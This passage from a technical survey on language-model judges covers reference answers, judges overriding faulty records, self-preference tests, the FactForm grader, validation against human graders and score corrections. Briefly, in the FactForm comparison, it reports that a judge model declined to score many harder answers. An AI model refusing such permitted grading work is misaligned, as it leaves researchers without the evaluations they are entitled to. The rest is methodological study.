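A missing reference can also cause false misses. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on 4,530 responses about solar-cell materials with answers computed by a program. Without the reference, Qwen3-8B accepted 45.7 percent of the wrong responses and rejected 41.1 percent of the right ones, little better than chance. With the reference, these rates fell to 17.0 and 7.3 percent. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted about 11 percent of wrong responses either way, but the reference cut its false misses from 30.7 to 16.6 percent.

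References help most when a question has one acceptable answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919 on such questions. It also concluded that a reference does harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs, as with summaries. The evidence for harm is weaker, because under one of the paper's two scoring methods the rise in wrongly flagged sentences could have been due to chance.

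### Judges that reject a matching answer

A judge can disregard the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* tested for this by replacing recorded answers with wrong ones. For the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", the researchers replaced the recorded answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, a name taken from another question. They had GPT-4o write a sentence stating each answer, and paired each sentence with each reference. They used SimpleQA's grading instructions, under which a judge should accept a sentence only if it matches the reference.

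*Judging Against the Reference* applied this method to thirteen judges and four question sets. The table shows how often three of the judges gave the verdict that followed from the reference on NQ-Open with random replacements.

| Reference | Answer | Verdict that follows | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5% | 88.1% | 97.1% |
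| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7% | 64.6% | 92.6% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8% | 74.9% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o rejected almost three-quarters of the answers that matched the new reference. Qwen 2.5 72B made fewer errors of this kind but accepted 35.4 percent of the true answers that contradicted the new reference.

These errors seem to come from the judges' own knowledge. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference was the answer the judge would have given. The errors were more common when the new reference was a famous person than an obscure one, and more common for facts that never change than for those that change quickly.

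Real records seldom contain mistakes as absurd as Bing Russell. When the replacement was plausible, such as one goalkeeper for another, GPT-4o accepted 71.2 percent of the answers that matched the record on NQ-Open. The figures for random replacements therefore overstate how often a judge would reject a match in practice, although 71.2 percent is still low for such a simple comparison.

The researchers tried several changes to GPT-4o's instructions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost on NQ-Open when they replaced the references.

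| Instructions | Loss with random replacements | Loss with plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Go only by the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Worked examples with replaced references | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Reason several times and take the majority verdict | 42.7 | 7.1 |

Telling GPT-4o to go only by the reference helped in both cases but did not solve the problem. Asking it to reason first helped with plausible references but made the problem worse with absurd ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, its reasoning was that the answer repeated an incorrect name and that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

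Changing the judge mattered more than changing the instructions. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Qwen3-30B lost 28.9 points on NQ-Open with random replacements, while the version trained to reason lost 7.2. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family. *Judging Against the Reference* calls the failure a fundamental limitation of language-model judges, but GPT-5's results suggest it is mostly a weakness of older judges.

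### Do judges favour their own model's answers?

A model that gives a wrong answer may repeat the mistake when it judges that answer. Krumdick's team found that judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses, especially without a human-written reference. But a judge's own responses differ from other models' in style and difficulty, so this comparison cannot separate favouritism from other causes.

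Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided this problem by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer. They took questions with source passages and changed one fact in the passages. In one example, they changed the rise in attendance in the US women's basketball league during Caitlin Clark's first season from 48 percent to 35 percent. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and about half of their answers repeated the planted error. All three models then checked every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

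For each answer, Selvam and Ghosh calculated

Δ = Y(own) − ½ [Y(other 1) + Y(other 2)]

Y is 1 if a judge flags an error and 0 otherwise, and "own" is the judge that wrote the answer. If Grok misses an error in its own answer and both other judges flag it, Δ is −1. A negative average would suggest that models judge their own answers more leniently than other models do.

Δ averaged −0.5 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.7 to +1.7) across the answers that contained a planted error, which came from 275 questions. The judges were therefore about as likely to catch these errors in their own answers as in other models' answers. Gemini caught 6.0 points more of the errors in its own answers than the other judges did, but it also caught the most errors in GPT's and Grok's answers. Such differences in general strictness roughly cancel out in the overall average.

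The result was less clear for answers without the planted error. Judges flagged their own answers of this kind 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. A person reviewed 25 of the flags on such answers and found that 22 pointed to some other real error and none was clearly a false alarm. Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the gap is not evidence of leniency, because their labels recorded only the planted error while the judges looked for any error. But if most of the flags were right, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own answers may be missing real errors. The study also tested only one model from each company, so it cannot show whether a judge favours related models.

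### Obey the record or consult other evidence?

A judge that disagrees with the record is sometimes right. Krumdick's team checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Benchmark designers can tell the judge to follow the record anyway, or let the judge consult other evidence when an answer does not match it.

*Judging Against the Reference* argues that a judge should compare the answer with the reference, even if the reference is implausible. The score then has a fixed meaning, and different judges should give the same score. If researchers later find a mistake in the record, they can correct it and regrade every model in the same way. Some tests also require the judge to follow the record, because they use invented facts or facts more recent than the judge's training.

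A judge allowed to overrule the record will sometimes do so wrongly. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges correctly reject some of the falsified references, but a judge has little basis for rejecting a reference when it cannot answer the question itself.

The argument against making judges follow the record strictly is that they will mark correct answers wrong whenever the record omits them. Running the judge again or adding more judges does not help, because they all use the same incomplete list. As with TREC's stored records, some systems are also wrongly marked down more than others, because models with the most recent knowledge are the most likely to contradict an outdated record.

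An incomplete record can make a judge overlook evidence it would otherwise use. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) showed this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They asked judges to check answers that cited an internet technical standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both standards. In some runs, they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record, so for those it wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

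| Judge | Errors caught from the documents alone | Errors caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Warning the judges that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. The warning also brought back some false alarms, in which a judge objected to an old standard that a newer one had only amended.

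These judges followed a faulty record, whereas GPT-4o had overridden one. Shah and colleagues do not claim to know why, and the two experiments used different models and tasks. One likely reason is that language models can recall who Mowgli's enemy is but only weakly recall which technical standard replaced another. *Judging Against the Reference* likewise found fewer overrides for fast-changing facts, which models recall less well. If this explanation is right, a judge's own knowledge gives little protection against mistakes in the record about obscure facts, which are also the hardest mistakes for people to notice.

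*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined a judge that compared 624 answers with stored references. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A grader can therefore accept matches and consult other evidence only when an answer fails to match, much as many projects send only unmatched answers to a language model. The drawback is that the grader's verdict then depends on a second source, which may also be wrong and may change between gradings.

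### How FactForm grades an answer

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* turns this policy into a grader called FactForm, which works in four steps:

1. A language model reads only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A program collects about 4,000 characters of text from the results.
2. The model summarises the text in a short factual note, or reports that the text does not settle the question.
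3. The judge receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form.
4. A program converts the completed form into a score from 0 to 1.

The model does not see the answer during the first two steps, so it cannot look for pages that support the answer. One note can also be used for every response to the same question.

The form has five fields: whether the answer commits to one candidate, how it relates to the references, whether the note supports it, whether the judge's own knowledge supports it, and whether it says anything false about what was asked. The judge uses the note only if the answer does not match a reference. It uses its own knowledge only if the note also does not address the answer and the answer differs entirely from the references.

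| What the form shows | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references; note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items; note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references; note silent; judge's knowledge supports the answer | 0.75 |
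| The same, but the judge is unsure | 0.5 |
| The same, but the judge considers the answer incorrect | 0 |

If the last field records a false statement about the thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The result is the form score, B. The judge also estimates the probability, h, that a careful human fact-checker would accept the answer. The final score is

s = 0.9B + 0.1h

The small share for h separates answers that would otherwise have identical scores.

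One of the test questions asks for the largest city in Ohio. The references give only variants of "Cleveland", which is out of date, and the response is "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." FactForm grades it as follows:

1. The response commits to one answer.
2. Columbus is different from every reference.
3. The note supports Columbus, so the judge does not need its own knowledge.
4. The response contains no false statement about the thing asked, so B is 1.
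5. If h is 0.99, the final score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999.

A judge that saw only the references gave the same response 0.

FactForm is better at filling gaps in a record than at catching errors in it. The response "Cleveland" would match the references and start with a score of 1 without being checked against the note. Only the field for false statements could then reduce B.

### FactForm against eight other graders

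To test FactForm, its developers drew 998 new answers from the EVOUNA dataset, whose verdicts follow the references. People labelled 400 of them by looking up the facts, without seeing the references, and judged 384 to be clearly correct or incorrect.

By this standard, about 30 percent of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct, and about 4 percent of those it marks correct were wrong.

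The table gives average credit instead of error counts because some graders award partial credit. *Balanced error* is the average of the two middle columns. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the judge in FactForm and in the three other language-model graders, which had access only to the references.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers (false matches) | Credit withheld from right answers (false misses) | Balanced error |
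|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Language model, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Language model, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

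FactForm had the lowest balanced error because it withheld much less credit from right answers. However, it gave wrong answers nearly three times as much credit as the binary judge did, which chose only between correct and incorrect. The binary judge might still be better for a benchmark whose main aim is to avoid rewarding wrong answers.

Some of FactForm's false matches came from loosely worded notes. One question asks which number on the Beaufort wind scale equates to a gale. The reference is 8 and the response was 9, but FactForm gave the response 0.98 because the note described gales as spanning forces 8 and 9. FactForm also rejected a correct answer. Asked which team has the nickname "Black Caps", a model answered "New Zealand Cricket". The human label was "correct", but FactForm read the name too literally and gave the answer 0.02.

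The test favors FactForm in one respect, because the human labels measured whether answers were true, while the other language-model graders were told to use only the references. On answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, FactForm's balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for those graders. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the binary judge did better, with a balanced error of 0.192 compared with FactForm's 0.244.

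Retrieved evidence accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still well below 0.112, so much of the gain came from the form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge. Adding the note to the binary judge's prompt lowered that judge's error to 0.095.

The advantage also depended on the model. When GPT-6.1 Terra was the judge, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 labelled answers that all four language-model graders scored, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the other three. Those differences could be due to chance. Terra had declined to score many of the harder answers under the other graders' instructions, so the comparison covers mostly easy cases, on which the graders' results were also close when DeepSeek was the judge.

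FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as a judge given only the references. The extra expense makes most sense when the record is old or incomplete. When the record is complete and current, comparing the answer with the references alone is cheaper and may be more accurate. FactForm also grades only the answer, so if a response cites a valid source missing from the record, its evidence would still need a separate check.

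## Testing the judge against human graders

The comparison that favored FactForm relied on 400 answers that people had labeled. Most evidence about a judge's accuracy comes from validation studies like this one, and their results depend on which responses the researchers sample and what they show the graders.

### Choosing the responses

Human graders can check a random sample of answers to see how often a judge errs overall, and a targeted sample to find errors in the cases that matter most. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (Knight, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) used both in a study of how an assistant retrieves details from old conversations. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra had graded 877 answers. The sample for human checking included 100 answers drawn at random, 5 that the automated grading had left unresolved, and 27 that helped to set an important threshold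 in the study. Seven answers belonged to more than one group, so the sample contained 125 answers in total.

On the random sample, the judge matched the humans' final grades in 92.9 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.805. On the whole packet, which also included the targeted cases, it matched them in 88.3 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.705. The whole-packet figures therefore understate how well the judge agreed with humans on ordinary answers.

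A random sample may contain too few responses with a rare label, so some studies fix the number for each label. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, checked 400 short answers from two models on five datasets. They took 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers for each combination, or 200 of each label. The approximate 95 percent margin of error for a share p measured on n responses is

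margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If people confirm 85 percent of a judge's "correct" labels, the margin of error is 5 percentage points with 200 responses and 16 points with 20. A sample of this size can therefore measure the judge's overall reliability for each label, but it can show only large differences between datasets.

The formula assumes that responses are independent, but they are not when many of them answer the same question. In Knight and colleagues' full packet, five of the 14 disagreements between the judge and the humans' final grades came from one question. In those five responses, the assistant said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The judge accepted the responses under the written rules, but the humans rejected them. A single question has less effect on the results of a study that uses many questions with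 few responses to each.

### What the graders see

The graders in that study each saw the question, the reference answer, the response and the grading rules. They worked separately and marked each answer correct, incorrect or unsure. They did not see the judge's grade or the reason an answer was selected.

Graders who see the judge's label may defer to it. This may be one reason TREC's assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first. Knowing why an answer is in the sample can also bias graders, because they may look harder for faults in an answer they know is suspect.

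The two graders initially disagreed on 22 of the 125 answers and settled these by discussion, still without seeing the judge's grades. A study needs both sets of grades, because the first grades show how well people agree when they work independently and the settled grades are a better standard for the judge. Other studies settle disagreements with a third grader or a majority vote. Some drop the responses on which people cannot agree, as Krumdick's team did with 14 percent of theirs, but this probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is by removing the hardest cases.

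Researchers also need a final test on responses that weren't used to improve the judge. For *BLUEX v2*, a set of written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) improved their judge's instructions by studying its disagreements with human graders. If they then measured agreement on the same responses, the result would overstate how closely the judge matches human graders.

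### Agreement with the record or with the facts

Comparing the judge with graders who see only the reference answer tests whether it applies the record as a person would. Testing whether its verdicts are true requires graders who look up the facts. The outdated record lists Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so graders who see only that record would mark the response "Columbus" wrong, while graders who look it up would mark it correct.

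| Grader | Human label | A judge that rejects "Columbus" appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the record | Incorrect | Right |
| Looks up the fact | Correct | Wrong |

Chauhan and colleagues used the first kind of grader, so their high agreement figures show that the judge reads the record well, but not that the record is right. An error in the record would lead the judge and both humans to the same wrong grade. FactForm's developers used the second kind, so they could find correct answers that the references had excluded.

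Reviewing disagreements between the judge and human graders can reveal faulty reference records. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) compared the grades from seven judge set-ups with their own hand grades for 93 answers. Among the disagreements, they found what they describe as two defective gold answers. The first listed only one of two properties named in the recording, so every response that gave both had been marked wrong. The second seems to have been a mistaken human label, since the response repeated all five categories in the gold answer word for word. After the corrections, agreement rose from 87 to 88 of 93.

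This review could not detect cases where the judge and the human graders gave the same wrong grade. To find those, someone has to check a sample of the matching grades against outside sources.

The same study shows that scores can be wrong even with a validated judge if researchers apply it incorrectly. A rule in the grading program sent only one category of question to the judge, and the main test set had none in that category. String matching therefore graded the whole set and rejected answers such as "Oxygen therapy" for "oxygen supplementation". Correcting the rule raised measured accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The validation data still differed from the main test, because the 93 answers used to choose the judge came from a different category of question and from synthesized speech, while the main test used human recordings.

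### Calculating agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

The table below adds totals to the first section's table of human and judge labels from *Beyond Case Law*, which tests models on Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o both wrote the answers and judged them. Two of the paper's authors also graded the answers, with the fire agency's official reply and the relevant legal documents in front of them.

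| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The observed agreement is the sum of the two cells where the labels match:

pₒ = 0.612 + 0.271 = 0.883

The agreement expected by chance comes from the totals:

pₑ = (0.621 × 0.720) + (0.379 × 0.280) = 0.447 + 0.106 = 0.553

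Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct responses that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of truly incorrect ones that it rejects. Here the human labels stand in for the truth:

sensitivity = 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85

specificity = 27.1 / 28.0 ≈ 0.968

The judge missed 15 percent of correct answers but accepted only about 3 percent of incorrect ones. A lenient judge could have the same kappa of 0.74, so kappa does not show this imbalance.

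The table shows that the judge's acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. By the human labels, only 1.4 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong (0.9 / 62.1), but 28 percent of those it rejected were right (10.8 / 37.9). A person who reviewed only the rejected answers would read 38 percent of all answers and find 92 percent of the judge's errors.

The paper's examples suggest that the judge tended to mark down responses that gave more specific details when the official reply was short. It also accepted some generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense. Both kinds of error depend on how a model writes, so the sensitivity of 0.85 may not hold for models other than GPT-4o.

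### Human agreement as a benchmark

The judge agreed with the human labels less (kappa 0.74) than the two human raters in the same paper agreed with each other (kappa 0.88). The next table gives the same comparison for three other studies. Its last column, calculated from the published agreement rates, shows the number of responses or grading criteria on which the judge disagreed with both humans.

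| Study | Kappa between humans | Kappa between judge and each human | Judge against both humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.93 | 5 of 400 |
| Knight and colleagues, random sample | 0.79 | 0.81 and 0.75 | Not calculated |
| Santos and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 | 18 of 200 |

When three graders choose between two labels, any disagreement leaves one of them alone. If the judge disagrees with human A on a responses and with human B on b, and the humans disagree with each other on h, the judge stands alone on

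(a + b − h) / 2

For Chauhan's team, the judge opposed both humans on (5 + 15 − 10) / 2 = 5 short answers, or 1.25 percent. For Santos's team, it opposed both on (21 + 26 − 11) / 2 = 18 exam criteria, or 9 percent.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. Chauhan's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared short answers with references. Santos's judge, the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, decided whether long written answers met individual criteria, such as naming the proteins involved in muscle contraction. Its errors were mostly lenient, which Santos and colleagues consider preferable for a benchmark that ranks models. But leniency preserves a ranking only if it helps all models about equally.

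They also describe agreement between humans as a practical ceiling for the judge, but a judge can exceed it. Chauhan and colleagues' judge agreed with one annotator more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. This can happen because each person makes occasional mistakes that the judge may not share. A judge can also match a low level of human agreement without being accurate, because the people may be unreliable.

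Kappas from different studies are not directly comparable, because kappa depends on how common each label is. Chauhan's annotators agreed on 97.5 percent of a sample with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which gives a kappa of 0.95. If nine answers in ten had been correct, the same rate of agreement would have given about 0.86. The safest comparison is between the judge and the humans on the same sample.

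### Why correlation is not enough

Some studies report only the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. Correlation shows whether the two rise and fall together, but it ignores a constant difference between them. Suppose humans and a judge score four responses as follows.

| Response | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 |

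The correlation is 1, but the judge gives every response the wrong score. Observed agreement is 0 and agreement expected by chance is 0.25, so kappa is −0.33.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 language models as judges in two steps. Three trained annotators had scored each of 1,994 responses as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Thirty-six models passed the first step, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a model's scores and the annotators' average.

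The second step compared each judge's average kappa with the annotators to the kappas between the annotators themselves, which averaged 0.801. The comparison used a z-score:

z = (κ of the judge − average κ between humans) / standard deviation of κ between humans

A z-score between −1 and 1 means the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Twenty-three models fell in this range. Another four scored above 1. The researchers call these models "super-consistent" and note that they may be more reliable than a person or may be oversimplifying difficult cases. The other nine models that had passed the correlation test failed this one.

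The exact number of passes means little, because the standard deviation was calculated from only three kappas, one for each pair of the three annotators. The published scores imply a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so small differences in kappa determined which models passed. Eighteen models would have passed under a stricter limit of 0.5 standard deviations, and 33 under a looser limit of 1.96.

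Correlation can also mislead when researchers compare whole systems. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared test for judges of cited answers, built on recent TREC contests. The test separately measures whether a judge ranks systems as the official scores do and whether it labels individual responses as people do. In one contest, a simple program that scored responses by their length and their overlap with the question had a correlation of 0.83 with the official coverage scores. Its Kendall's tau was only 0.38, so it put about three in ten pairs of systems in the wrong order. In another contest, the same program ranked systems better than either language-model judge did.

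The source of the official scores also matters. In one of the three contests, a model from Meta's Llama family produced them. By Kendall's tau, a Llama judge agreed with those scores more closely than a Qwen judge did, while the Qwen judge agreed more closely with the official scores in the other two contests. Farzi's team attributes this to the shared model family. The differences were small, but such a comparison partly measures how similarly two models grade.

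The organizers keep the human labels secret until the evaluation ends. Otherwise developers could train a model on the labels, and it would appear to judge well because it had memorized them.

### When a judge fails on a rare label

High overall agreement can hide a complete failure on a rare label. If only 3 percent of responses are refusals, a judge can miss all of them and still agree with human graders on the other 97 percent.

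*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in its own judge. The study examined how language models weaken authors' claims when they revise research papers, and whether those claims had been overstated before the revision. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled 482 claims by comparing them with a sheet of each paper's methods and results. Two doctoral students then labeled 40 of these claims from the same material, without seeing the judge's labels.

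| Judge's label | Share of all 482 claims | Claims checked | Both students agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 52% | 12 | 9 |
| Overstated or contradicted | 5% | 12 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 15% | 8 | 4 |
| Not covered by the sheet | 28% | 8 | 4 |

The judge labeled 12 of the 40 claims "overstated or contradicted", and the two students never both accepted that label. Across all 40 claims, one student agreed with the judge on 19 and the other on 21, and both agreed with it on 17. Only one student agreed with the judge on the six other claims where it had any support, so at least six of the 12 "overstated or contradicted" labels were accepted by neither student.

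A random sample of 40 claims would have included only about two with this label. Even if people had rejected every such label in the full set, overall agreement would have fallen by only 5 percentage points. But the study's question depended on this label, so Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the judge's verdicts.

Instead, two other students checked a different selection of claims against the full papers. Both students thought a model's revision had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed that 20 of those were overstated or contradicted. Overstated claims were therefore not rare in that selection, although the evidence-sheet judge could not identify them reliably.

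The 40-claim sample is also limited because the researchers chose claims by the judge's label. It shows how often people confirmed each label but not how many overstated claims the judge had called "supported". A full check needs to measure, for each label, how often humans confirm the judge's use of it and how often the judge assigns the label to claims that humans gave that label.

### Answers corrupted on purpose

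Human labels are expensive, and a sample may contain few examples of a particular error. Researchers can create more examples by adding that error to good answers, then test whether the judge detects it.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), made five versions of the reference answers to 100 questions:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference without changing its meaning.
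2. A program marks the phrases that carry facts and excludes those that share words with the question.
3. The model ranks the phrases by importance, and the most important ones are divided among four groups.
4. The model falsifies one group after another, which produces four increasingly inaccurate answers.

A good judge's scores should fall as the number of errors rises, giving a correlation close to −1. Six language models that scored each answer directly had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a tool that splits the answer and reference into claims and compares them, reached −0.87.

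The test suits RAGAS because RAGAS also measures roughly what share of the facts is right, but a benchmark may only need to measure whether the response answers the question. For example, one question is whom the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted versions change dates and other details but still name British rule, and only the fourth changes this to Spanish rule. A judge that gives full credit until the fourth version would grade the answer correctly but have a weaker correlation.

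People therefore also need to check the corrupted answers. Two evaluators compared the model's versions with an expert's for 20 questions, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in 85 percent of pairs, but agreement between them was poor, with a kappa of 0.11 on the corrupted versions.

The same method can test a judge that grades answers and evidence. The table applies it to the Marie Curie question from the first section, starting from a strong response that gives 1911 and cites the recorded page.

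| Change to the response | Label the judge should give |
|---|---|
| Write "nineteen eleven" instead of 1911 | Strong |
| Change 1911 to 1903 | Wrong |
| Delete the source | Weak |
| Cite the page on the 1903 physics prize instead | Weak |
| Replace the answer with "I don't know" | Refused |

The first row is a control. Without harmless changes, a judge that rejected every altered response would pass the test.

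To test a program that checks revised papers for unsupported qualifications, Liao and colleagues inserted 441 sentences of known types into real paragraphs as controls. The program, which also uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, caught 97 percent of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless sentences.

Real sentences seem to have been harder to classify. When a second language model checked the revised papers, it agreed with the first on 97.2 percent of sentences, but kappa was only 0.66 because few sentences contained such qualifications. If the two models flagged sentences equally often, each flagged about two-thirds of the sentences the other did.

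## From judge error to corrected scores

Once researchers have measured how often a judge errs, they can use the error rates to correct its scores. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it depends on assumptions that often fail when a benchmark compares several models.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a share θ of a model's responses is truly correct. The judge accepts most of these, along with a few of the wrong ones:

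judged score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (judged score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

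The judge of fire-safety answers in the previous section had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968. If it accepts 70 percent of a model's responses, the corrected score is

(0.70 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.668 / 0.818 ≈ 0.82

This judge understates the score of any model that is right more than about 18 percent of the time. A lenient judge overstates most true scores. For example, Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates every true score below 75 percent.

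Now suppose a second model also gets a judged score of 70 percent, but the judge recognises its correct answers more easily because of how they are phrased, so sensitivity rises to 0.95. Its corrected score is 0.668 / 0.918, or about 73 percent. The two models have the same judged score, although the first is nine points better. A researcher who measured the error rates on the first model and reused them for the second would correct both scores to 82 percent.

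### Four labels instead of two

With more than two labels, a table of error rates replaces sensitivity and specificity. Each column of the table below, which uses invented numbers, shows how often a judge gives each label to responses that people would give the label at the top of that column.

| Judge's label | Truly strong | Truly weak | Truly refused | Truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
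| Weak | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

This judge often misses bad evidence and labels 40 percent of weak responses strong. If M is the table written as a matrix, then

judged shares = M × true shares, so true shares = M⁻¹ × judged shares

Suppose the judge labels 48 percent of responses strong, 20.7 percent weak, 10.5 percent refused and 20.8 percent wrong. Solving the four equations gives true shares of 40, 30, 10 and 20 percent. The judge's labels understated the share of weak responses by almost a third.

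The larger table needs more human labels because it has twelve independent error rates instead of two. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades, with 200 human labels for the correction. For the grade "weak accept", the true number was 250, the judge's average count was 312, and the corrected average was 265. For "weak reject", the true number was 300, and the correction changed the average from 322 to 280, which is only slightly closer. The corrected counts for these two grades also varied three to five times as much between simulations as the judge's counts. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories when there are too few examples to estimate their error rates.

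### How uncertain is a corrected score?

A corrected score is uncertain because the judge graded only a sample of possible responses and because people measured the judge's error rates on another, usually smaller, sample. Many published intervals account only for the first source of uncertainty.

In an invented test, the judge accepts 700 of a model's 1,000 responses. People and the judge both grade another 200 responses, chosen at random from the same model. People accept 163 of these and the judge accepts 139. The judge rejects 25 that people accept and accepts 1 that people reject. Its sensitivity is therefore 138/163, or 0.85, and its specificity is 36/37, or 0.97.

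The usual margin of error for the judged score of 70 percent is 2.8 points, so its interval does not come near the corrected score of 82 percent. For the corrected score, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the judged score, n is the number of responses that only the judge graded, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. Human graders marked m₁ responses correct and m₀ incorrect. Multiplying the square root of the variance by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable for small samples. In their simulations, intervals built this way contained the true score about 95 percent of the time. At most levels of accuracy, intervals around the raw judged score almost never did.

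Researchers can also find the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs of items in different reviews of the same paper. On 164 labeled pairs, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small labeled sample, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. When the classifier called fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs similar, the correction gave a negative share of similar pairs, which they replaced with zero.

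In the invented test, the correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The 200 human labels alone give a score of 81.5 percent with a margin of 5.4 points, narrower than the corrected score's 6.6. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score has lower variance than a score from the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85 percent, even with unlimited judge labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

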